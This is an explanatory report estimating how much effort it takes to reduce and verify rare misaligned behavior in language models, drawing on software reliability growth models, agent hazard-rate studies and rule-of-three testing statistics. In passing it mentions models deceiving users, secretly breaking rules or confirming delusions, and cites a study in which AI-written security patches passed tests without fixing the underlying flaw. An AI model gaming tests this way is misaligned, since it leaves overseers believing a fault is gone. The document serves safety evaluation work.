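# Estimating the cost of driving rare misaligned behavior toward zero

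## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Misaligned behavior is anything an artificial intelligence (AI) system does against the intentions of its developers or users. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behaves this way when it deceives its user, secretly breaks a rule or gives harmful help. Developers train models against such behavior, screen their inputs and outputs, and monitor them in use. These measures make misbehavior rarer, often much rarer, but no developer has shown that they eliminate it. The open question is how much effort further reductions would take. Cutting the rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand may take as much effort as the previous tenfold cut, or ten times as much, or it may be impossible with current methods.

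Very small rates of misbehavior matter because people use these systems so heavily. If a model produces a billion outputs a day and misbehaves once in a million outputs, it misbehaves about a thousand times a day, or 365,000 times a year. Its developer would need a rate below about 2.7 in a trillion to expect less than one failure a year. Real traffic is already on this scale. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A year later, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, announced that its models reach more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

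### Rates, nines and harm

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use over which they occur, measured in outputs, tasks, hours or miles. Engineers often express reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 99% to 99.9% reliability, so a failure rate of one in a million corresponds to six nines. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large online services, describes a system that handles 2.5 million requests a day. It may return 250 errors a day at 99.99% reliability, or 25 with one more nine.

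A failure rate also depends on the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system encounters in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, take over the user's moral judgments or script the user's personal decisions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those on software development. If people seeking personal advice replaced programmers, the overall rate would rise even if the model stayed the same.

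In the same study, Sharma and colleagues graded each case as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe problem, in which the model confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. That rate is better than three nines, but at an assumed hundred million conversations a day it comes to about 76,000 a day. The figure counts conversations with the potential to distort someone's beliefs. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations. The researchers consider this a likely undercount, since people seldom return to the chat to report what happened next.

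How often a system fails and how much harm each failure does are separate quantities. Google contrasts two faults in an address-book application: one stops profile pictures from loading, the other shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. An equal number of errors would be a nuisance in one case and, in the other, a reason to shut the service down. Residual risk takes both quantities into account. It is the failure rate that remains after all mitigations, weighted by the harm that a failure does:

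R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

where each p is the rate of one kind of failure and each h is the harm that one such failure does. Suppose that system A fails once in 10,000 outputs and each failure does one unit of harm, while system B fails once in ten million outputs and each failure does 10,000 units. B fails a thousand times less often than A, and its residual risk is ten times higher. A developer who reports only the combined figure hides which of the two situations holds. Reporting only the frequency has its own danger, because a developer can gain two nines by removing common, trivial faults and leave nearly all the harm in place.

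### Finding, fixing and verifying

Developers have to find failures, fix what causes them, and verify that the remaining failure rate is as low as they believe. "The cost of one more nine" can mean the cost of any of these three tasks.

Rarer failures are harder to find. If a fraction p of outputs are failures, someone reading outputs at random needs to read about 1/p to find one, which means a hundred at a rate of 1% and a million at a rate of one in a million. Common faults also surface first, so the same amount of debugging removes fewer failures over time. Targeted search can find failures faster, but it misses those it does not target. The filter that Sharma and colleagues used to discard irrelevant conversations also discarded about one in ten of the relevant ones.

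The cost of fixing a failure need not depend on how rare it is. One change to the training data may remove a whole family of related failures, or only a single example. User feedback can also be an obstacle. In the Claude study, users gave a thumbs-up to the problematic conversations more often than to the average one, so training on user approval could reinforce the fault a developer needs to fix.

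Verification means showing with stated confidence that the failure rate is below a given level. With random sampling, each additional nine of reliability takes roughly ten times as many test outputs, even if the model is already good enough. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of testing infeasible on a limited computing budget. It also estimates that models with indistinguishable scores on standard benchmarks can differ substantially in how often they fail.

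These costs fall on different people and can change independently. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) makes a related distinction in a model of human work with AI agents, with separate terms for specifying a task, checking the output and correcting errors. Even with perfect checking, some work would remain, because a person can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

### Three cost curves

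Let p be the failure rate and E the total effort spent so far, measured in whatever unit suits the case, such as engineer-hours, dollars, training examples, or test outputs. Three simple relations between p and E cover most claims about how much effort each additional nine of reliability takes.

If the failure rate p falls exponentially with effort E, then p = p₀·exp(−kE), where p₀ is the starting rate and k sets the speed of the fall. Each unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. A tenfold cut therefore takes ln(10)/k, or about 2.3/k, units of effort from any starting rate, so each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort.

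In a power law, p is proportional to E^(−a), so dividing p by ten means multiplying total effort E by 10^(1/a). That factor is 10 when a = 1 and 100 when a = 0.5. The additional effort needed for each nine grows by the same factor, so when a = 1, each nine takes ten times as much additional effort as the one before, and more than all the earlier ones together.

A floor is a level the rate does not fall below, however much more of the same kind of effort a developer adds. One way to write this is p = f + (p₀ − f)·exp(−kE), where f is the floor. The floor may be real, as when a training method cannot reduce some class of failures, or it may come from measurement error. If the grader (the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) wrongly flags one in 10,000 clean outputs, the measured rate stays near one in 10,000 even for a system that never fails.

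The table gives the total effort under each curve as a multiple of the effort that brought the system to 1%. The exponential columns assume a starting rate of 10%, and the last column has a floor of one in 20,000.

| Failure rate | Exponential | Power law, a = 1 | Power law, a = 0.5 | Exponential with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 10 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 0.01% | 3 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.3 |
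| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | out of reach |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | out of reach |

Estimates of the effort needed to reach a rate of one in a million range from five times the initial effort to a hundred million times, so the choice of curve matters far more than the details of any one curve. The exponential curve and the curve with a floor are almost impossible to tell apart until the rate nears the floor, so a developer who has gone from 1% to 0.1% on schedule has learned little about whether 0.001% is possible.

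The effort of finding, fixing and verifying need not follow the same curve. Finding by random reading and verifying by random sampling both follow a power law with a = 1 as a matter of arithmetic, but fixing might follow any of the three curves. Each additional nine could take the same effort to achieve as the one before it, but ten times as much effort to prove.

### The march of nines

The best-known claim about these curves comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy said that an almost perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo car around 2014 had made him think the technology was close. But a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, he explained, and after it comes a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount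 of work," as in the exponential column of the table.

Karpathy's remark is a hypothesis drawn from experience. He offered no measurements, and he guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in about five years, or roughly one every two years. If a company's staff, data and computing power grow quickly, each nine can take the same time but much more effort than the last.

Other engineers are less optimistic. Google warns that an incremental improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before. If the increment is a nine, this is the power law with a = 0.5, though Google's chapter is about servers, where the money is spent on redundant machines and on engineers who could have built something else. *The March of Nines*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on his site The Technium, records both the equal-work rule and a tenfold rule as workplace folklore.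 Kelly's explanation is more useful than either rule. He argues that the next nine takes a new method or a new way of organizing the work, rather than more of the same work. On that view, each method has a floor below which it cannot push the failure rate, so steady progress requires a series of inventions, with no guarantee that the next one arrives.

A rough calculation from 2022 illustrates how much more reliable models might need to become. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes a hundred decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions, or ten nines. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had by then reached about 99.997% with a text-generating model, which is three failures in 100,000. The gap is a factor of about 300,000. On the exponential curve, closing it takes five or six more nines, each requiring the usual effort;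 on the power law with a = 1, it takes 300,000 times all the effort spent so far. The comparison is dated, and it favors the drivers because it counts only their fatal errors but every failure of the model. By The Technium's figures, injury collisions happen about once per million miles, a hundred times as often as deaths, and counting those alone lowers the drivers' reliability to eight nines.

### Compounding over long tasks

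Low failure rates matter even more for AI agents, which carry out a task through a long chain of actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. If each step succeeds independently with probability q, and the task needs all N steps, the whole task succeeds with probability q^N. A hundred-step task therefore succeeds about 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step, 90% at 99.9%, and 99% at 99.99%. Likewise, an agent that misbehaves once in a million steps does so in about one of every thousand tasks of a thousand steps each. Liang uses the formula to calculate how often a person must check an agent's work. For each unsupervised stretch to be 80% reliable, the person must check every 22 steps if the agent is 99% reliable per step, and every 223 steps if it is 99.9% reliable.

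At first, data on real agents seemed to fit this picture well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) reanalyzed results from METR, a research organization that tests agents on tasks and records how long each task takes a human. A constant hazard rate, meaning a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time, explained the results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. A constant hazard rate implies that each further nine of reliability divides the feasible task length by ten. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99.9% on tasks of under a minute. METR had found that feasible task length doubled every seven months, so each nine would arrive about two years after the last, which is close to Karpathy's recollection. Like the Tesla figure, this estimate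 measures time and not effort.

Ord revised that view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If the hazard is highest at the start, short tasks fail more often than the constant rate predicts, and high reliability is further off. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found the opposite trend within long runs, where average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error. These findings can both be true. In a mixed set of tasks, the hard ones fail early and those that remain are mostly easy, so the pooled hazard declines even if the hazard within each run stays level or grows. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard declines within a run, but curves of success against task length cannot.

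Independence between steps is the weakest assumption in the formula. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would allow, and infers that errors at different steps are correlated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from an older coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Dependence can also help, because errors clustered in a few runs leave more runs without any. In the model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, survival over long runs depends mainly on how often the agent notices an error and recovers. Recovery helps less with misbehavior than with ordinary mistakes like failed edits, because some misbehavior, such as sending a password to a stranger, cannot be undone.

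## Reliability growth models: what it costs to find and remove faults

Engineers have tracked how testing improves reliability since at least 1962, when J. T. Duane of General Electric plotted the failures of aircraft generators, a jet engine and other machines. Such records are the longest-running evidence on how much effort it takes to find and fix enough faults to gain each further nine of reliability. Engineers analyze them with reliability growth models, which a National Academies Press study of defense purchasing defines as models that estimate how reliability improves with the amount of testing.

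In these models, a fault is a defect in the system, such as a wrong line of code, and a failure is what happens when someone's use of the system triggers the fault. One fault can cause many failures, or none in the system's lifetime.

### The test, fail, fix cycle

Testers run the system until it fails. Engineers trace the failure to a fault, change the design and run the system again. *Reliability Growth Testing*, a chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, sets four conditions for real progress: the engineers must identify the fault, eliminate it, prove in practice that the correction works, and confirm that it causes no new ones. Meeting the first condition incurs the cost of finding a fault, and meeting the second incurs the cost of fixing it. The other two incur verification costs, which come with every repair and grow as the system becomes more reliable.

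Predicting how fast the failure rate falls requires simplifying assumptions. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) lists four that are common in the field. Each fault causes failures at a constant rate r, as long as people use the system in the same way. Different faults cause separate failures, so their rates add. Removing one fault doesn't change the rates of the others. Engineers notice and correct a fault the first time it causes a failure.

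Under these assumptions, a fault of rate r gets through a testing time t undetected with probability exp(−rt). If it survives, it adds r to the failure rate, and if testers have caught it, it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore r·exp(−rt), and the expected failure rate of the whole system is the sum over all faults:

p(t) = r₁·exp(−r₁t) + r₂·exp(−r₂t) + …

If all N faults have the same rate, this is N·r·exp(−rt), the exponential curve, and each nine takes the same 2.3/r hours of testing. The result is very different if the rates differ widely, as the table shows for two imaginary programs with 100 faults each and the same initial failure rate. In the first, all the faults have the same rate. In the second, 20 faults each cause a failure once in 100 hours, another 20 once in 1,000 hours, and so on, up to once in a million hours for the last 20.

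| Hours of testing | Failures per hour, equal faults | Failures per hour, spread faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.094 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.0094 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000000005 | 0.00094 |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.000092 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.0000074 |

After 10,000 hours the program with equal faults is nearly perfect. The other one improves tenfold each time total testing grows tenfold, which is a power law with a = 1. Testing for a time t removes most faults with rates well above 1/t and hardly any with rates well below it, so further testing keeps reaching new groups of 20 faults. The power law ends only when the rarest group is gone. Improvement would be slower if rare faults outnumbered common ones. If each group held about three times as many faults as the next more common group, a would drop to 0.5, and each additional nine would take a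 hundred times as much total testing.

Real programs look much more like the second column. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) give a reason in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. A fault deep inside a program does harm only if the program reaches that line, which may depend on a dozen yes-or-no decisions. The fault's failure rate is then a product of many probabilities, and products of many random factors tend toward a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They tested the idea on 28 of the known faults in a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, and the failure rates were close to the prediction.

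Bishop and Bloomfield cite spreads of 2.6 to 3.5 for operating systems and other products from IBM and the computer maker Stratus. The spread is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate at which faults show up. With a spread of 3, a fault one standard deviation above the middle shows up about 400 times as often as a fault one standard deviation below it.

### A worst-case bound

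The sum over faults also yields a guarantee for engineers who know none of the individual rates. Bishop and Bloomfield first published it in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996). After a long test, a fault with a high rate has almost certainly gone, and a fault with a very low rate hardly matters, so the most damaging rate lies somewhere between. The derivative of r·exp(−rt) with respect to r is (1 − rt)·exp(−rt), which is zero at r = 1/t. A fault with that rate contributes 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718, and no fault can contribute more. N faults together therefore satisfy

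p(t) ≤ N/(e·t)

For 100 faults and 1,000 hours of testing, the limit is 0.037 failures per hour, or one every 27 hours. The program with spread faults in the table has about a quarter of that failure rate. After 10,000 hours, the limit is one failure every 272 hours. The limit applies to the average over many such programs, and an individual program can exceed it by chance.

The bound also shows how quickly testing becomes impractical. By Bishop and Bloomfield's 2002 formula, a team that wants a 90% chance of one year without failure may need up to 10N/e years of testing, or about 37 years for ten faults. To reach one failure in a billion hours, the level aviation authorities require for critical aircraft systems, a program with a single fault may need 42,000 years of testing. If the team knows that the faults' failure rates are log-normal with a spread of 3, these figures fall by a factor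 of about 2.8, but halving the bound on the program's failure rate still takes twice as much testing.

The bound is also somewhat reassuring. A program with a finite number of faults can follow a power law with an exponent below 1 for a long time, but not forever, because such a curve falls more slowly than 1/t and would eventually cross the bound.

### The Duane and Musa-Okumoto models

Duane started from data and had no theory of faults. He found that if F is the number of failures so far and T the total testing time, then

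F/T = k·T^(−a)

where k is a constant. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The current failure rate follows a parallel line, lower by the factor 1 − a, because the average still includes the bad early days.

*Reliability Growth Models*, another chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, puts the exponent a between 0.1 and 0.6, usually between 0.35 and 0.5, and recommends 0.4 for planning. Each additional nine multiplies total testing by 100 if a is 0.5, about 320 if it is 0.4 and about 720 if it is 0.35.

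The exponent partly reflects how a program is managed. The manual associates 0.1 with teams that correct only the faults they happen to run into, and 0.6 with a vigorous program that fixes faults quickly. Small differences in the exponent greatly affect how much testing is needed. In one of the manual's planning examples, raising it from 0.40 to 0.41 cuts the necessary testing from 9,000 hours to 7,600.

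For software, Malaiya (2020), in his lecture *Software Reliability Growth*, presents two kinds of model, exponential and logarithmic. The best-known logarithmic model is the one that John Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto published in 1984. They assumed that each fix removes the same fraction of the remaining failure rate, so that after m fixes

p = p₀·exp(−cm)

where c sets how much each fix achieves. As p falls, the wait for the next failure gets longer, and over testing time the rate becomes p(t) = p₀/(1 + p₀·c·t). After enough testing this is a power law with a = 1.

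The models therefore make different predictions about fixes as well as testing. The table assumes that each failure leads to one fix and, for the power laws, that testing is well under way.

| Model | Testing needed for one more nine | Fixes needed for one more nine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal faults | the same amount as for the last nine | a tenth as many as for the last nine |
| Musa-Okumoto | 10 times the total so far | the same number as for the last nine |
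| Duane, a = 0.5 | 100 times the total so far | 10 times as many as for the last nine |
| Duane, a = 0.4 | 320 times the total so far | 32 times as many as for the last nine |

Karpathy's rule that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work holds for testing in the first row and for fixing in the second. It holds for neither testing nor fixing under Duane's model.

### What debugging records show

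Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analyzed the test record of a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to failure (the average running time until the next failure) after every tenth failure from the 40th to the 130th. Four of their ten estimates show the trend.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure |
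|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Total testing grew by a factor of 11.7 while the mean time to failure grew by a factor of 3.65. This gives an exponent of about 0.53, at the upper end of Duane's usual range. If the trend continued, making failures ten times rarer would take roughly 80 times all the testing so far.

That extrapolation is fragile. The exponent is about 0.45 up to the 80th failure and 0.60 after it, so the curve was getting steeper, as expected if the number of faults is finite. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, the failure rate could fall another tenfold at the old exponent only if the program had started with more than 1,500 faults.

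The outlook is better if effort is counted in fixes instead of hours. Over the whole record, each nine corresponds to about 160 further failures and fixes, and that number was not rising. A Musa-Okumoto curve fitted to the same points predicts that the next nine would take only about ten times the testing so far. Data from one program therefore support estimates of both ten times and 80 times. Littlewood and Strigini caution that this is a single piece of evidence, but they add that they consistently saw diminishing returns in their other work.

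Edward Adams collected more dramatic evidence from IBM's large software systems. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults he studied each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Removing one such fault lowers the failure rate by about two failures per 100 million hours, and engineers could remove all of these faults without any single customer noticing.

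Rare faults appear more often when a system has many customers. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years on one machine occurs about twice a year across 10,000 machines. Heavy use therefore exposes rare faults that no test laboratory could find, which is an advantage for the developers of popular AI systems, but it also means that the failures happen to users.

### The NASA calculation

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked how long debugging would take to reach the aviation standard, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In program A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over the first six bugs. A straight line through the logarithms of these probabilities gives a fourfold reduction per fix, so each additional nine of reliability takes about 1.6 fixes,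 however reliable the program already is. This constant proportional reduction is the Musa-Okumoto assumption, and it looks very encouraging.

The target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs per second, the program can fail on only about three inputs in a quadrillion (10^15). On the fitted line, A1 reaches this rate once engineers have removed 23 bugs. But failures are so rare by then that finding the 23rd bug takes about 10^14 test inputs. At a tenth of a second each, that is 340,000 years of testing, roughly three times as long as it takes to find the previous 22 bugs combined. For the other five programs, engineers would have to remove between 9 and 58 bugs, and finding the last one would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

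Even with much faster testing, finding enough of the faults can take decades. Butler and Finelli also considered a slow system, with one input per minute, that engineers could test a thousand times faster than real time. The last bug that had to be removed from A1 would still take 42 years to appear. Language models are easier to run in parallel, but even at ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, 10^14 trials would take more than a century.

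The fitted line also overstates the effect of later fixes. Most of A1's improvement came from the first two steps, which cut the failure rate by factors of 9 and 41. The next three each cut it by a factor of only about 1.5. At that pace, the program would need about 65 more fixes, rather than the 17 the fitted line predicts. The extra fixes would make little difference to the search, because the time it takes to find a failure depends on the failure rate, not on how many fixes came before.

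Under A1, equal work per nine is compatible with diminishing returns, because the number of fixes can grow steadily while the search for each one grows much faster. Which pattern a team sees depends on the relative costs of fixing and searching. Suppose each nine takes one fix costing $10,000, and producing and grading one test output costs a tenth of a cent. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, finding the next failure costs about $10, so nearly all the team's spending goes to the fix. At one in ten million, the search costs as much as the fix, and at one in a billion it costs a million dollars. After several nines at about the same cost, the team might reasonably expect more at that cost, shortly before it began to rise about tenfold with each nine.

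Some software has still become extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, cite an estimate of four failures in 100 million hours for potentially safety-related functions in some control and monitoring systems. For aircraft software that had prompted official safety directives, a tentative estimate was one failure in 10 million to 100 million hours. These figures come from long use in the field. They suggest that careful design and many machines in service can make a system much more reliable than its makers could have made it by testing and fixing alone, though trustworthy data of this kind are scarce.

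### Repairs that fail or cause new faults

The bound so far assumes that every fix works. The simplest correction allows for fixes that do nothing. If a fault causes d failures on average before engineers remove it, Bishop and Bloomfield show that the bound becomes N·d/(e·t). A team that needs three attempts per fault therefore needs three times as much testing to reach the same bound. This factor is the same at every level of reliability, so each additional nine still takes ten times as much testing as the last.

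Fixes that create new faults are more serious. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, says they are common, and that even after a perfect fix nobody knows how large the removed fault was. If one fix in five introduces a fault similar to the original ones, the total number of fixes rises by only a quarter. The danger is a new fault that is much worse than the original ones. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and most growth models ignore this possibility. To be sure that a fix did no such damage, an engineer has to run the program for a long time without failure, and the more reliable the program already was, the more testing this takes.

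A similar problem occurs in mechanical systems. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems warns that strengthening a weak part can shift the stress to a neighboring part that the weak part had been protecting, as a fuse protects a circuit.

Ongoing development limits how low the failure rate can stay. Suppose developers introduce v new faults per hour of use, through new features and bad fixes, and remove one fault after each failure. If the system fails fewer than v times per hour, they add faults faster than they remove them, and faults accumulate until the failure rate rises to v. The failure rate therefore cannot stay below v indefinitely, however good the debugging is. A company that adds one fault a month to software used for a million hours a month should expect about one failure per million hours in the long run. To get below that rate, it has to introduce fewer faults per change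 or make changes less often.

### How far the analogy with neural networks holds

Developers of language models follow much the same cycle. They or their users find a bad output, the developer trains the model against it, and testing resumes. Common failures also surface first. The argument for widely spread failure rates seems to apply as well, since a model may misbehave only when an unusual request coincides with a long conversation and a particular tool, and the frequency of that combination is again a product of small probabilities. If so, random testing will have the same diminishing returns for language models as for ordinary software.

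The analogy with software is weakest for fixing faults. A programmer's patch usually changes a few lines, and the growth models assume that it leaves all other faults alone. Retraining adjusts weights throughout the network, and all of the model's behavior depends on those weights. One round of training may therefore remove failures that nobody has found yet, in which case each added nine of reliability would take less work than the models above predict. It may also revive an old failure or create a new one where nobody is looking. Growth models do not show which effect is larger.

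A neural network may also have no faults to count. Littlewood and Strigini note that a conventional program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until someone corrects the fault. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts. If we define a fault as a type of situation in which the model sometimes misbehaves, N depends on how finely we divide the situations. Splitting each of 100 types into ten raises the bound N/(e·t) tenfold without changing the model. The bound is of little use for a neural network unless somebody finds a natural unit to count.

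Replacing the model resets much of the process. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems advises engineers to expect a break in the Duane line after a major redesign and to start a new one. AI developers release new models several times a year, and tests of the old model count only to the extent that the new one has the same weaknesses. Replacing the model therefore adds to the cost of testing, but it is also the way to get below a floor in the failure rate. Kelly had this in mind when he wrote that the next nine of reliability takes a new method.

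Finally, the growth models assume that the way a program is used stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. People keep finding new uses for language models, and some people look for prompts that make the model misbehave.

### When search becomes cheap

In most of the cases above, finding the next fault was the expensive part. Computer security in 2026 shows what can happen when finding faults becomes easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities (security flaws) in CyberGym, an academic test set, at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its strongest models to find and repair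 flaws in important software.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 findings, some of them unreviewed, to the software's maintainers, who had released fixes for 629.

A lower count circulated more widely. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The 217 and the 629 both come from Anthropic's data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix,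 whether or not they answered the report.

The trend also depends on which count is used. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck calculated that between early September and early November the project added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes. On the broader count, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, from 6% (97 of 1,596) on May 22 to 12% by November. The May figures come from a copy of the dashboard's text on the Openwall (2026) mailing list. But over those five months reports arrived at about 21 a day and patches at about three, so the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from roughly 1,500 to 4,500. Some of that increase is delay, because patches take time to write, but flaws are clearly being found faster than they are fixed.

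Between finding faults and removing them, someone has to decide which findings are real. Anthropic wrote in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and that human capacity to validate them was the bottleneck. It has since sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them, which shifts the work to them without reducing it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, of the first 34 he published, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and had not yet decided on nine.

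Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI-assisted search, says that his team verifies every finding first and that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it reported. Checking each finding takes time, which limits how many the team can handle.

Most of the flaws may matter little, as in Adams's data. VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have used.

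AI could in principle do the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two mid-2026 models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to patch six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the software does. Few patches succeeded. Many closed only some of the routes to the flaw or satisfied the tests without removing the cause, and some subtly changed the program's behavior. The cases were deliberately hard, and stronger models may do better. A patch that passes its tests but leaves the cause in place is especially harmful because the team stops looking for a fault that is still there.

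## How much testing it takes to show that a failure rate is low

A patch or a round of training can pass every test and still leave a rare failure. A short calculation based on the number of tests gives how rare that failure must be. The same calculation applies to surgical operations, test drives and chatbot outputs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each output independently with probability p. It then gets through n test outputs without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures can ask which values of p would have made such a clean result unlikely, where "unlikely" conventionally means a chance of 5% or less. The highest rate that remains compatible with the result satisfies

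(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This means that if the true rate were above 3/n, n trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the size of the series.

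Safety tests of language models have the same weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the chance that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 requests would get a perfect score on public sets of harmful requests. The chance is 73% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests, and 59% on AdvBench, which has 520. The largest set in the review had 2,100 requests, and a perfect score on it shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 700.

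The rule also requires n to be the number of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly as n. A reported 0% with no denominator is even less informative, since two failures in 1,000 also round to 0%. The paper selected one document per developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

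### The price of each nine

The table shows how many clean outputs a tester needs for 95% confidence. Its illustrative price for producing and grading each output is a tenth of a cent if a model does the grading and $1 if a person does.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed | Cost with a model as grader | Cost with a person as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $0.30 | $300 |
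| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $300 | $300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $3,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $300,000 | $300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $3 million | $3 billion |

Each row requires testing ten times as many outputs as the one above it, however easy it was to lower the failure rate. If an afternoon's change to the training data took a model from one failure in 10,000 outputs to one in a million, showing the new rate would still take a hundred times as many outputs as showing the old one. Only sampling shortcuts, which concentrate the tests on inputs likely to cause failures, can avoid this increase.

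Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than showing that the failure rate is much lower. Showing that the rate is below p takes 3/p clean outputs at 95% confidence, 4.6/p at 99%, and 6.9/p at 99.9%, while lowering p tenfold takes ten times as many outputs at any of these levels. A tester with a fixed budget can therefore be very sure that the failure rate is below a modest bound, but can hardly support a claim that it is far lower.

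These figures are minimums because they assume no failures during the test. With one failure, the tester needs about 4.7/p outputs in total to support the same claim, and with two, about 6.3/p. A model that only just meets its target will usually fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the target, it has a 22% chance of producing 3/p outputs without a failure. At a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%, so a developer trying to show six nines should aim for about seven.

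Retesting a model until the result is clean doesn't show that its failure rate is low. A model whose true failure rate equals the limit passes a single test only 5% of the time, but if the developer makes cosmetic changes and repeats the test 14 times with fresh prompts, the chance of at least one clean result exceeds 50%.

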